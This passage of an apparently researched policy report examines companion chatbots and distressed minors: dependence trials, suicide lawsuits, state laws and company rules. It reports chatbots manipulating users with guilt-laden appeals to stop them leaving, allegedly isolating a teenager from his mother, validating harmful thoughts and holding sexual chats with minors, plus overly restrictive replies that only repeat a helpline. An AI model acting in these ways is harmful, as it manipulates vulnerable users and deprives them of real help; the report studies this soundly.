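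The table compares the sociable versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Liking the chatbot | +5.4 |
| Relying on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

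The sociable versions lost much of their appeal. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at parting increased, and did so faster with the sociable versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction.

About 23% of participants followed that pattern. For every 23 people who used a sociable version instead of a cold one, one more person followed it, which implies roughly 25% of people with the sociable version and 21% with the cold one. When the conversations were also personal, one more person followed it for every 11.

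This is not yet dependence as defined above. The researchers did not test whether anyone was unable to cut down, and the sociable versions had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health. After a month, people who discussed personal matters had very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but this seems to be because the political conversations helped.

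The trial also gives little support to the relational style. The sociable versions made people only slightly more willing to share personal information, by an average of 2.5 points, and did not improve their health. If the same were true of suicidal teenagers, a company could limit an assistant's claims of feelings and friendship without losing many disclosures. But the participants were ordinary adults, and the average could hide a much larger difference among people who find it hard to confide.

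At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Attachment was strongest with a moderately sociable version, and the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less sociable than that. Making such a model a little less sociable would therefore probably reduce attachment without making it as cold as the version that upset people.

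In another trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to Replika every day for three weeks or played word games. The two groups' social health and relationships did not differ significantly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. But with only 183 participants, the trial was too small to reveal much about severe dependence. If one user in 100 became severely dependent, the Replika group of about 90 would contain about one such person on average, and often none.

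### Whether loneliness comes first

Lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make teenagers lonelier, or both may be true. Neither Kim and colleagues' experiment nor a large international survey by Gallup can show which is the case.

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and that these users were lonelier than the rest. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the loneliness or the companion use came first.

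The survey does show that most of these users have friends. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if the other 7% all used AI companions, they would make up only 7 of the 33 percentage points, so at least 26 points, or nearly four in five companion users, would be people with such a friendship. Some isolated teenagers have only a chatbot, but they are unusual, as the English school survey also found. Gallup found that having no trusted adult outside the family stood out as a characteristic of young people with no friendships of any kind.

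To find out whether anxiety and depression come before dependence or after it, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Of the 36 articles on dependence that Diel and colleagues reviewed, only one was longitudinal. In it, Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Those who were anxious or depressed at the start were more likely to be dependent on AI later, apparently because they used it to escape. Dependence at the start did not predict later anxiety or depression.

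This study is the best evidence on minors, and it goes against the view that dependence damages their mental health, but it isn't strong enough to settle the matter. Its two surveys could miss a harm that takes longer to develop. Huang and colleagues adapted their questions from scales for other technologies, and they measured anxiety and depression rather than loneliness. They published the study in 2024, before many of today's companion features existed. No longitudinal study of dependence in minors appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026.

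A newer study of adolescents, *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, links dependence to emotional abuse as well as anxiety. The adolescents took the survey only once, and it didn't cover whether AI use interfered with their lives, so the study can't show that any of them met the second half of the definition. If abused children do rely on chatbots more, a rule that assumes every teenager has a parent to turn to would serve them badly.

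In adults, loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article for an app developer's website, reports that people who used social chatbots more became lonelier, and lonelier people used chatbots more. A meta-analysis of 21 papers, which Diel and colleagues cite, also found links in both directions.

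Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, tried to explain how chatbots might do harm. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Those still heavily engaged after a year spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The lack of in-person time accounted for most of the link between heavy engagement and lower well-being.

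Their title says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being, but the evidence is weaker than that word suggests. Engagement at the start had no direct link with well-being a year later. The important links are between chatbot use, time with people and well-being, and the researchers took all three measures from the second survey. A man who lost his partner in month ten might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, and his answers would count as evidence of displacement. Only 37% of participants returned for the second survey, and the less happy ones were more likely to return.

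Together, these studies provide stronger evidence that distress leads to heavy use than that heavy use leads to distress. But the use could still be harmful, because a teenager who turns to a chatbot out of loneliness might otherwise have found a friend. None of the studies of minors measured this.

### Evidence that companions help

Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session over a week, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. But loneliness fell in the control group too, and the paper suggests that people may have experienced the researchers' daily check-ins as caring. The analysis also included only those who completed all seven days, so it may have missed people who dropped out because they disliked the chatbot.

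The most quoted evidence on suicide comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published by Bethanie Maples and colleagues in 2024. Thirty of the students (3%) said that Replika had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. They volunteered this without being asked directly, so the true number may be higher. Replika is built around a relationship with the user, and for some of these students, a chatbot that acted as a friend may have been the reason they stayed alive.

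The survey can't show that Replika kept the 30 students from attempting suicide, because it had no comparison group. Most people with suicidal thoughts don't attempt suicide, and nobody knows how many of the 30 would have held off anyway. The students were adults who had already used Replika for at least a month, so the survey missed people who had quit sooner because they found it useless or upsetting. About 90% of the students were lonely, compared with roughly half in similar student surveys. A student who died, or who came to harm because of the chatbot, also could not have answered.

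Thirty people saying that a chatbot saved them is still more than an anecdote, and it is a good reason to run a proper trial. But we can't work out from this how many lives a relational chatbot saves for each user it harms, because the survey didn't count the users who were harmed.

### Appeals that stop users leaving

Julian De Freitas and colleagues audited how six popular companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, five of the six used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. Their chatbots made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or wrote as if they were physically holding the user back.

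In experiments with American adults, users who received the appeals stayed much longer, with up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This fits the pattern of wanting without liking better than anything in the ordinary trials does.

These appeals use affectionate language, but a company could remove them and keep every kind of warmth that might help a distressed teenager. The one app without them was designed for wellbeing, so they are a choice, not an unavoidable result of friendliness. A rule against delaying a goodbye would need one exception, because a suicidal user's goodbye may be about suicide, and the chatbot should then ask about it.

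### Three deaths and the lawsuits that followed

The families of three teenagers who died by suicide have made the most serious allegations about dependence. The claims below are allegations from their legal complaints, not court findings, and their lawyers chose which messages to quote.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. Her complaint describes months of romantic and sexual conversation with a chatbot that played a fictional character and told him it loved him. He withdrew from his family, left the basketball team and found ways to get back online when his parents took his phone. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character. The complaint says that after he mentioned suicide, the chatbot brought the subject up again, and no one was alerted.

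If these details are accurate, he was dependent by the definition used here, because he couldn't cut down and his life suffered. Character.AI expressed sorrow, pointed to new safety features and argued that its chatbots' output was constitutionally protected speech. Google said it had not designed or run the app. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue.

The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2023, sued the same companies in September 2025. They allege that a Character.AI chatbot called Hero offered her sympathy and loyalty while drawing her away from other people, and that other characters had sexual conversations with her. She repeatedly told Hero that she was thinking about suicide. By the family's account, Hero told her not to think that way and said the two of them would work through it together, but it neither directed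 her to help nor told an adult. Character.AI said it cared about users' safety and had invested heavily in it.

In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from Colorado, New York and Texas, including the Peraltas', on undisclosed terms. Because of the settlements, the claims in Garcia's and the Peraltas' cases will not be tested at trial.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and gradually made it his closest confidant. It allegedly told him it knew him in a way his brother did not, and advised him against confiding in his mother. The complaint also says that it gave him harmful information, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone intervening.

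OpenAI denied in November 2025 causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk for years before using it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI had earlier admitted that those safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The case was still pending in early 2026.

| Case | Warmth | Agreement | Secrecy | Missing escalation |
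|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer | Central: a romantic relationship | Alleged in part | He concealed some of his use | Alleged |
| Peralta | Alleged: loyalty that replaced other people | Hardly: it objected to her thoughts | Not the main complaint | Central |
| Raine | Alleged: a claim to know him best | Alleged: it validated harmful thoughts | Central: advice not to tell his mother | Alleged |

All three families allege that the company failed to involve another person. The warmth they object to is mostly the relational style, in which the chatbot declares love or claims special understanding. The allegation that ChatGPT gave Adam harmful information fits none of the four columns because it concerns a request the chatbot should have refused.

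Juliana's case is the most difficult one for anyone who defends warmth. If the complaint is right, Hero was kind to her and told her not to think about suicide, but still left her with only a chatbot for support. Adam's case is a problem for anyone who would rely on helpline numbers, because if OpenAI is right, more than 100 suggestions to get help were not enough for him.

More suits followed in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on the same day, that their complaints share long identical passages, and that many of their claims echo earlier ones against Meta over social media. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The number of suits shows how worried people are, but it can't show how often chatbots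 cause harm, because hundreds of millions of people use them and some would have died by suicide anyway.

### Comparing the expected harms

Suppose a rule makes chatbots colder towards all minors. It does more harm than good if

**help lost × value of that help > dependence avoided × harm of that dependence.**

"Help lost" is the number of at-risk minors who would have got help, or stayed safer, with a warmer reply. "Dependence avoided" is the number who would have become dependent on a warmer chatbot. The other two terms are averages per person.

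Some invented numbers show how the comparison works. Take 100,000 minors who use a chatbot:

1. Suppose 1%, or 1,000 of them, tell it about suicidal thoughts in a year.
2. Suppose colder replies lower the share of these who get help by two percentage points. Then 20 lose help.
3. Suppose the result of the British trial applies to all 100,000. Then one in 23, or about 4,350, avoid the pattern of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less.
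4. The rule does more harm than good only if losing help is, on average, more than 217 times as bad as showing that pattern.

The pattern may be no worse than missing a television series that got worse, so the ratio of 217 is not decisive. The share of those 4,350 who would have become truly dependent is unmeasured, and it could reverse the answer. If it is only one in 50, the rule prevents 87 cases of dependence, and losing help needs to be only about four times as bad as dependence for the rule to do more harm than good. Most people would say it is that bad, at least if the help sometimes prevents a suicide attempt.

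| Term | Closest evidence | Measured in minors? |
|---|---|---|
| Share who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts | OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users of all ages show signs of severe distress | No |
| Help lost when replies are colder | None; adults were slightly less comfortable sharing personal information with cold chatbots | Never |
| Value of that help | 30 adult students who said Replika had stopped them | Never |
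| Dependence avoided when chatbots are colder | One more person in 23 with a warning sign, among adults | Never |
| Harm of dependence | No link with later anxiety or depression in Huang's study | Barely; no study has measured lasting impairment |

The two harms may also overlap, which the comparison doesn't account for. A dependent teenager who reaches a crisis may tell only the chatbot, as the Peraltas say their daughter did, so dependence can also keep a teenager from getting help. That strengthens the case for limits. But a colder chatbot might drive a lonely teenager to a less careful app, and then the rule would prevent less dependence than it seems to.

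In the adult trials, the attachment came from simulated emotion, friendship and claims of experience. A rule that removed only those might prevent most of the dependence while taking away very little help. Reliance in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues was likewise most closely linked to behaviours other than kindness. The case is much weaker for a rule that also removes acknowledgement and concern, because there is hardly any evidence that these make anyone dependent.

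## What laws and company rules require of replies to minors

Most laws on how chatbots treat minors do not restrict ordinary kindness. California, Washington, Oregon and Connecticut all let a chatbot acknowledge a teenager's feelings and express concern, though none requires it. Together, their laws restrict sexual and romantic content, appeals that keep a user from leaving, and attempts to come between minors and their families. But a few vague phrases could discourage useful replies, and some companies have gone further than any of these laws require.

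### The 12 state laws

By September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). JCOTS's count of states with chatbot laws was higher, at 16 by the end of July, probably because it included laws on other kinds of chatbot, such as those for therapy. All 12 companion laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. They also require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Ten of the 12 add duties towards minors.

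The reminder intervals in the table come mainly from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a comparison by a firm that tracks state legislation.

| State | In force by September 2026 | Reminder that the chatbot is an AI | Extra rules for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Every three hours for minors | Yes |
| Colorado | No | Every three hours | Yes |
| Connecticut | No | Hourly for minors | Yes |
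| Georgia | No | Every three hours | Yes |
| Hawaii | Yes | Notice required | Yes |
| Idaho | No | Every three hours for minors | Yes |
| Iowa | No | Every three hours | Yes |
| Nebraska | No | Every three hours for minors | Yes |
| New York | Yes | Every three hours | No |
| Oregon | No | Every three hours for minors | Yes |
| Rhode Island | No | Every three hours | No |
| Washington | No | Hourly for minors | Yes |

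The nine laws not yet in force take effect in 2027, so there is almost no experience of how companies will apply them.

The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. Those of Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply to almost any chatbot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others apply only to chatbots that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The narrower laws can still cover a general-purpose assistant. Route Fifty's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025) lists ChatGPT among the chatbots covered by California's law.

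Oregon's narrower definition covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. A company could try to avoid the law by stopping its assistant from asking teenagers how they feel. If that worked, the company would also be exempt from the suicide protocol. JCOTS sees little point in separating companions from other chatbots, because people use both for companionship and the risks come from the same technology.

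### Friendship, praise and goodbyes

Washington has the most detailed restrictions on relational behaviour of the four. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. These are techniques that cause a chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user", and the law lists eight:

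1. prompting a minor to come back for comfort or company;
2. praising a minor excessively to create attachment or prolong use;
3. imitating a romantic partner;
4. acting hurt, lonely or abandoned when a minor wants to leave, cut down or delete an account;
5. encouraging isolation from family and friends, or reliance on the chatbot alone;
6. encouraging a minor to keep things from parents or other trusted adults;
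7. discouraging breaks, or suggesting that a minor needs to return often;
8. presenting gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

Most of this list fits the evidence on dependence well. A company can remove guilt trips, secrecy and romance without making its chatbot less kind. The bereaved families' lawsuits allege several of these behaviours.

The ban on prompting a minor to come back is harder to apply in a crisis. "Tell me tomorrow how it went with your mum" prompts a suicidal girl to return, but it also encourages her to talk to her mother. The ban has no exception for messages that imitate caring contacts, so it would probably stop a company from having its chatbot write to a minor a week after a crisis.

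The phrase "emotional relationship" is also broad enough that, read strictly, it could include months of sympathetic conversation with no manipulation. Washington's legislators probably didn't intend this, because the law's opening findings list "accessible emotional support" among the possible benefits of companion chatbots.

Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) contains a list very similar to Washington's, but it applies only to manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction". A company whose chatbot asks a suicidal boy to check in tomorrow, purely for his safety, would therefore have a better defence in Connecticut than in Washington, where the test is mainly what effect a technique has.

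The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from making statements that would lead a minor to think they were talking to a human. Its examples include claims to be sentient, expressions of romantic interest, and statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user". The last example refers to a chatbot pretending to need the minor, rather than to a minor's dependence on the chatbot. The bill also restricts affirmations meant to keep a minor online, guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye, and serious misrepresentations of what the chatbot can do.

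California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice that the chatbot is an AI, reminders to take a break and measures against sexual content for users known to be minors. It has no rule on praise, friendship or dependence. Child advocates had preferred a stricter bill, AB 1064, which the governor did not sign.

None of the four states bans first-person language. In The Nexus of Privacy's post *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, an advocate asked Washington to add the use of "I" or "me" to its list of manipulative techniques, but the final law doesn't include it. The change would have ruled out "I'm sorry to hear that" and pushed companies towards the awkward third-person style of the transparent chatbot that adolescents liked less in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

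The next table applies three of the laws to replies a chatbot might give the 14-year-old who wrote "nobody would notice if I was gone". The results are interpretations of the laws' wording, and a court could disagree with them.

| Reply | Washington | Oregon | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds painfully lonely, and your safety matters." | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "It breaks my heart to hear that." | Probably allowed | Unclear: it may imply sentience | Probably allowed |
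| "I'd notice, because I'm your friend." | Unclear: it may prolong an emotional relationship | Unclear: it may misrepresent what the chatbot can do | Allowed, unless meant to prolong use |
| "Come back tomorrow and tell me how you are." | Probably barred | Probably allowed | Allowed, unless meant to prolong use |
| "What would help you stay safe tonight?" | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear: it may count as crisis intervention |

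California's rules for minors don't restrict any of these replies. The warm reply that doesn't claim to have feelings is lawful in all four states, so a company that wants to be kind to a distressed teenager can safely start with that reply.

### What a suicidal user must receive

The minimum in every state is a referral. In Washington, "automated or human-mediated responses" are enough if they direct the user to crisis resources. The law doesn't regulate tone, so a company could comply with either a kind reply or the flat sentence "This message may indicate a risk of suicide", as long as it included a helpline number.

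Oregon requires AI companion apps to provide contact details and a link for 988, or for a youth peer-support line if the company knows the user is under 25. *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026), a press release from the crisis charity Lines for Life, describes the law as requiring apps to connect teenagers in crisis to human care. But a link is only a referral, and the law doesn't require a warm handoff to the next helper.

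California's wording is a bigger problem for warm replies. Companies there need a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". This is presumably meant to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, but asking "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" also produces content about suicidal ideation. From July 2027, companies must also report annually on their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". A cautious lawyer might conclude that the chatbot should show the helpline and say nothing else about the subject.

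Legislators probably didn't intend this, and a duty to report on protocols doesn't clearly create a separate ban. But this wording is the most likely to produce a cold reply when a young person mentions suicidal thoughts. Washington's version is clearer because it targets content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it, so a chatbot can still ask about suicidal thoughts.

California, Oregon and Washington also require companies to disclose how many crisis referrals they make. These figures could show whether a protocol is working, but they are a poor measure of how much it helps users. If a chatbot repeated its referral after each of the ten refusals in the audit by Nepal and colleagues, the company could report 11 referrals from one conversation. If the chatbot made a single referral and then asked what was stopping the user from calling, the company would report one.

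Oregon's law deals best with users who stay suicidal after the first referral. It requires companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what further intervention the chatbot provides. Connecticut has a similar requirement, but only for how the chatbot makes another referral. Colorado and Georgia require companies to escalate their response to repeated or severe signs of crisis, according to Tobey and colleagues.

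Clinical practice for chatbots is not settled, so each company could probably find an expert to defend its approach. Even so, Oregon's rule leaves room for judgement, and a clinician is unlikely to recommend repeatedly giving the same phone number to someone who has explained why they won't call.

### Connecticut and mental health services

Lawyers at one firm have described Connecticut's law as much stricter than it is. DLA Piper (2026) reported in a May client alert that companies may not offer companion chatbots to minors if the chatbots are foreseeably "capable of" various harms. Tobey and colleagues, of the same firm, repeated this in September. The enacted law requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed harms. It does not contain the ban that the firm described, which may come from an earlier version of the bill.

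The stricter rule would have come close to banning companions for minors, because almost any chatbot can give a harmful reply if a user pushes hard enough. The enacted rule requires companies to take precautions, although the industry's standards are unclear and the industry helps set them. A company that relied on the lawyers' summary might withdraw a chatbot that the law lets it offer.

One of the listed harms is offering mental health services to a minor. The law defines these as services to treat or stabilise "a patient's psychiatric disability", and its examples include counselling, peer support and crisis intervention. It exempts chatbots designed for this purpose if their developers follow clinical best practices and meet several other conditions. A general-purpose assistant would not normally qualify.

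Comforting a lonely teenager is probably not a mental health service under this definition. Helping a suicidal teenager work out how to get through the night is harder to classify, because a court might call it crisis intervention. A company worried about this could limit its chatbot to expressing sympathy and giving a crisis line number. The teenager would then miss out on practical help, which seemed to matter at least as much as warmth to the adults surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues. Only the attorney general can enforce this part of the law, so companies may face less pressure than in a state where families can sue.

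### Unfinished rules in Colorado and new ones in California

Colorado is still deciding what its law will mean in practice. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to estimate users' ages and protect minors from sexual content and "simulated emotional dependence", according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. That phrase could mean that a chatbot pretends to depend on a teenager, as in Oregon's law, or that it makes the teenager depend on it.

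Colorado's proposed rules are closer to the second meaning. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that companies would have to prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependence or isolation. Minors could control whether a chatbot keeps information from earlier conversations, and a notice that it is an AI would stay on screen throughout. A permanent notice may suit a distressed teenager better than a reminder that interrupts her, and letting her choose whether the chatbot keeps that information is better than removing its memory altogether.

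The state published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would appear only shortly before they apply. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that the promise isn't binding and that the state hasn't defined the phrase. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, wants objective safety criteria. At the same stage, the privacy group EPIC and two consumer and child-safety organisations argued for stronger rules.

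California added to its 2025 law on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies whose companion chatbots are available to children must also assess risks, check ages, publish a child safety policy and set defaults that only a parent can change, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. Session limits are a sensible way to reduce heavy use without changing the chatbot's tone. But if a limit cuts off a teenager who has just mentioned suicide, it would have the same effect as an abrupt refusal, so companies need a way to let such a conversation finish.

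### Federal and Chinese rules

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law by mid-2026, and a White House order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws. JCOTS reports that the order exempts child safety, which led several states to focus on minors. The age limits in these laws therefore reflect both what states thought they could pass and evidence that minors are more vulnerable.

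Proposals in Congress differ widely. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors. The CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off rewards and push notifications. Parents could use those tools without making the chatbot's replies any colder.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots' effects on children. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The orders require information and set no rules for replies, but a company under investigation may become more cautious.

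China's internet regulator proposed more direct intervention in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. Companies would have to have a person take over when a user explicitly mentioned suicide, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. They would also need a guardian's consent before a minor used AI for emotional companionship. A human takeover solves the main weakness of a link, because somebody learns that the user is in danger. But it could also deter teenagers who confide in a chatbot because no person is listening.

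### Company rules

OpenAI's written rules come closest to calling for warmth without intimacy. Its December 2025 principles for teenagers say its models should treat teenagers with warmth and respect, but rule out romantic roleplay and first-person intimacy. The principles easily allow "That sounds painfully lonely" and clearly prohibit a declaration of love, but it is less clear whether they allow "I care about you."

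Google similarly bans simulated intimacy with minors, and neither company's rule requires a flat tone. But written principles don't guarantee what a model will do. In tests by Mock and colleagues, chatbots often failed to respond properly to simulated teenagers who hinted at suicide.

Meta restricted what its chatbots discuss with teenagers as well as their conversational style. In August 2025, after Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed romantic conversations with children, the company said it would train its chatbots to direct teenagers to expert resources instead of discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters but kept its general assistant available to them.

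Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors and Anthropic's minimum age of 18 restrict access but don't regulate the tone of replies. Anthropic allows other organisations to build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards, so a 15-year-old might talk to Claude through a tutoring app whose makers have thought little about how it should reply to a user in crisis.

An age limit lets a company avoid deciding how warm its chatbot should be with a child, but it doesn't help a child who lies about her age to get in, because she will get the replies the company designed for adults.

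### The case for strict limits

The strongest argument for strict rules is that some of the harm is irreversible and companies have had years to prevent it voluntarily. JCOTS draws this lesson from social media, where voluntary commitments mostly failed and the lack of public data delayed action. The evidence on causes is limited, but if legislators wait for more, children will be using the products in the meantime.

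Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, reports that parents of children harmed by chatbots and social media want the state to strengthen its new law. They object to phrases such as "reasonable measures", which they believe leave too much to the companies. Their objection is fair, because a company that writes its own safeguards and also decides whether they are reasonable has an interest in choosing a low standard.

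In its 2025 advice on AI and adolescents, the American Psychological Association called for firm boundaries around simulated relationships. It argued that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a chatbot's accuracy and intentions. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, went further that year and recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions.

These positions have different consequences for a suicidal teenager. The psychologists' advice allows a kind reply that is honest about coming from an AI. Common Sense Media's advice would remove the companion altogether, which makes sense if a companion is likely to handle the crisis badly, as the 2025 test of 25 chatbots suggested. JCOTS recommends regulating design features rather than content. If applied carefully, this would restrict features that pressure users to keep chatting, but still let a chatbot talk about suicide.

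### The case for narrower rules

Ambrose (2026) makes the opposing case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides show a need for regulation, but argues that legislators are copying social media rules that don't suit chatbots. In Ambrose's view, bans, compulsory age checks for everyone and legal time limits would cut children off from useful tools without addressing specific dangers.

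The alternative combines parental controls with an optional setting that marks a device's user as a child. Ambrose also wants policymakers to address children's conversations about suicide directly. These conversations are a better target than warmth in general because a bad reply could do the most harm there, and a rule limited to them would not change the chatbot's manner in other conversations.

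The weakness of parental controls is that they rely on parents. They work best for teenagers whose parents are attentive and kind, and the teenagers at greatest risk may have parents who are neither. Parents who don't know that their child has thought about suicide, like many in Jason Jones's study, have no reason to change a setting.

Ambrose also advises against making sycophancy a "scapegoat" and against accepting the idea that chatbots are addictive. The doubts about addiction are reasonable because few studies have followed minors over time. The advice on sycophancy is less convincing. Flattery is hard to define in law, but agreeing with a suicidal teenager's worst beliefs could be dangerous, and developers can reduce such agreement without making a chatbot cold.

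### Whether vague rules make companies colder

A company has more to fear from an intimate reply than from a cold one. If a chatbot tells a boy that it loves him and he later dies, his family can show a court the message. But if he closes the window after being shown a helpline number, nobody may ever know that a kinder reply would have kept him talking. Vague rules add to this imbalance because a company that isn't sure what is allowed can avoid the question by keeping its replies well within the limit.

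Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* made a similar argument about an earlier draft of the Washington law. It warned that vague definitions and requirements would make compliance a "guessing game", and that uncertainty about how to determine users' ages might lead companies to restrict lawful services for everyone. It also criticised "excessive praise" as a subjective standard, and the final law still contains that term. A chatbot might praise a teenager who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts by saying "I'm proud of you for telling me". The law covers praise only when its purpose is to create attachment or prolong use, but a company can't easily prove the purpose of what its software says, so the simplest precaution is to remove the sentence.

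Damages set by statute are probably not the main pressure. Oregon lets injured users claim at least $1,000 per violation. Suppose an assistant has ten million conversations a year with minors there, and one in 10,000 contains an affirmation that a court would consider unlawful:

1. That makes 1,000 violations.
2. If every affected user proved an injury and sued, the minimum bill would be $1 million, plus legal fees.

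A large AI company could pay this easily, and most users would never sue. Wrongful-death cases and actions by attorneys general are a bigger threat, and they don't depend on the wording of these laws. Clearer wording would help, but companies would still have an incentive to be cautious.

Some companies have done more than the law required. When Meta announced in August 2025 that its chatbots would stop discussing suicide with teenagers, none of the four state laws existed. Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors that November, although no state had ordered it to. It mentioned questions from regulators when it explained the decision. So outside pressure can lead companies to stop offering some conversations, not just soften their style. But both companies also faced bad publicity, and Character.AI faced lawsuits over deaths, so these cases don't show that vague legal wording was responsible.

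Other evidence suggests that companies haven't made their assistants cold in general. In September 2026, when California's law was in force and OpenAI was defending lawsuits, Claude Opus 5.5 and three OpenAI models in the audit by Nepal and colleagues nearly always offered to keep talking after a simulated user refused help. But the user had no stated age, and the audit didn't include any extra safety layers for teenagers.

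Companies can also respond to a strict rule by seeking an exemption. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are pushing for state laws that exempt some of their key products. A company that wins an exemption has less reason to make that product colder, but it also has no duty under that law to handle a crisis properly.

No published study appears to have compared chatbots' replies to minors before and after one of these laws took effect. Researchers could do so when Washington's and Connecticut's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. They could send the same messages from simulated 15-year-olds in those states and in states without such laws, once in December 2026 and again in the spring. Clinicians who don't know where or when the replies were collected could then rate them for acknowledgement, concern and practical help. Comparing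 states would not reveal a change that a company made everywhere at once, so the researchers would also need to compare the two dates. They would still have to separate the laws' effect from that of ordinary model updates, perhaps by also sending the messages from simulated adults.

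## What a reply to a young person in distress should contain

Nobody appears to have tested a complete crisis reply from a chatbot on suicidal teenagers. Clinicians and crisis lines broadly agree on what a helper should do, though, and researchers have tested several of the parts separately. Adapted for a chatbot, a good reply would take these steps:

1. acknowledge what the young person has said;
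2. ask directly about suicide;
3. judge how serious the danger is;
4. attend to immediate safety;
5. name a specific person or service;
6. ask what stands in the way of contacting them;
7. stay until somebody answers;
8. return to the subject later.

The steps will usually take several messages, and an emergency changes their order. If a girl says she is about to harm herself, the first line of the reply should give her the emergency number.

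### Acknowledging the feeling and asking about suicide

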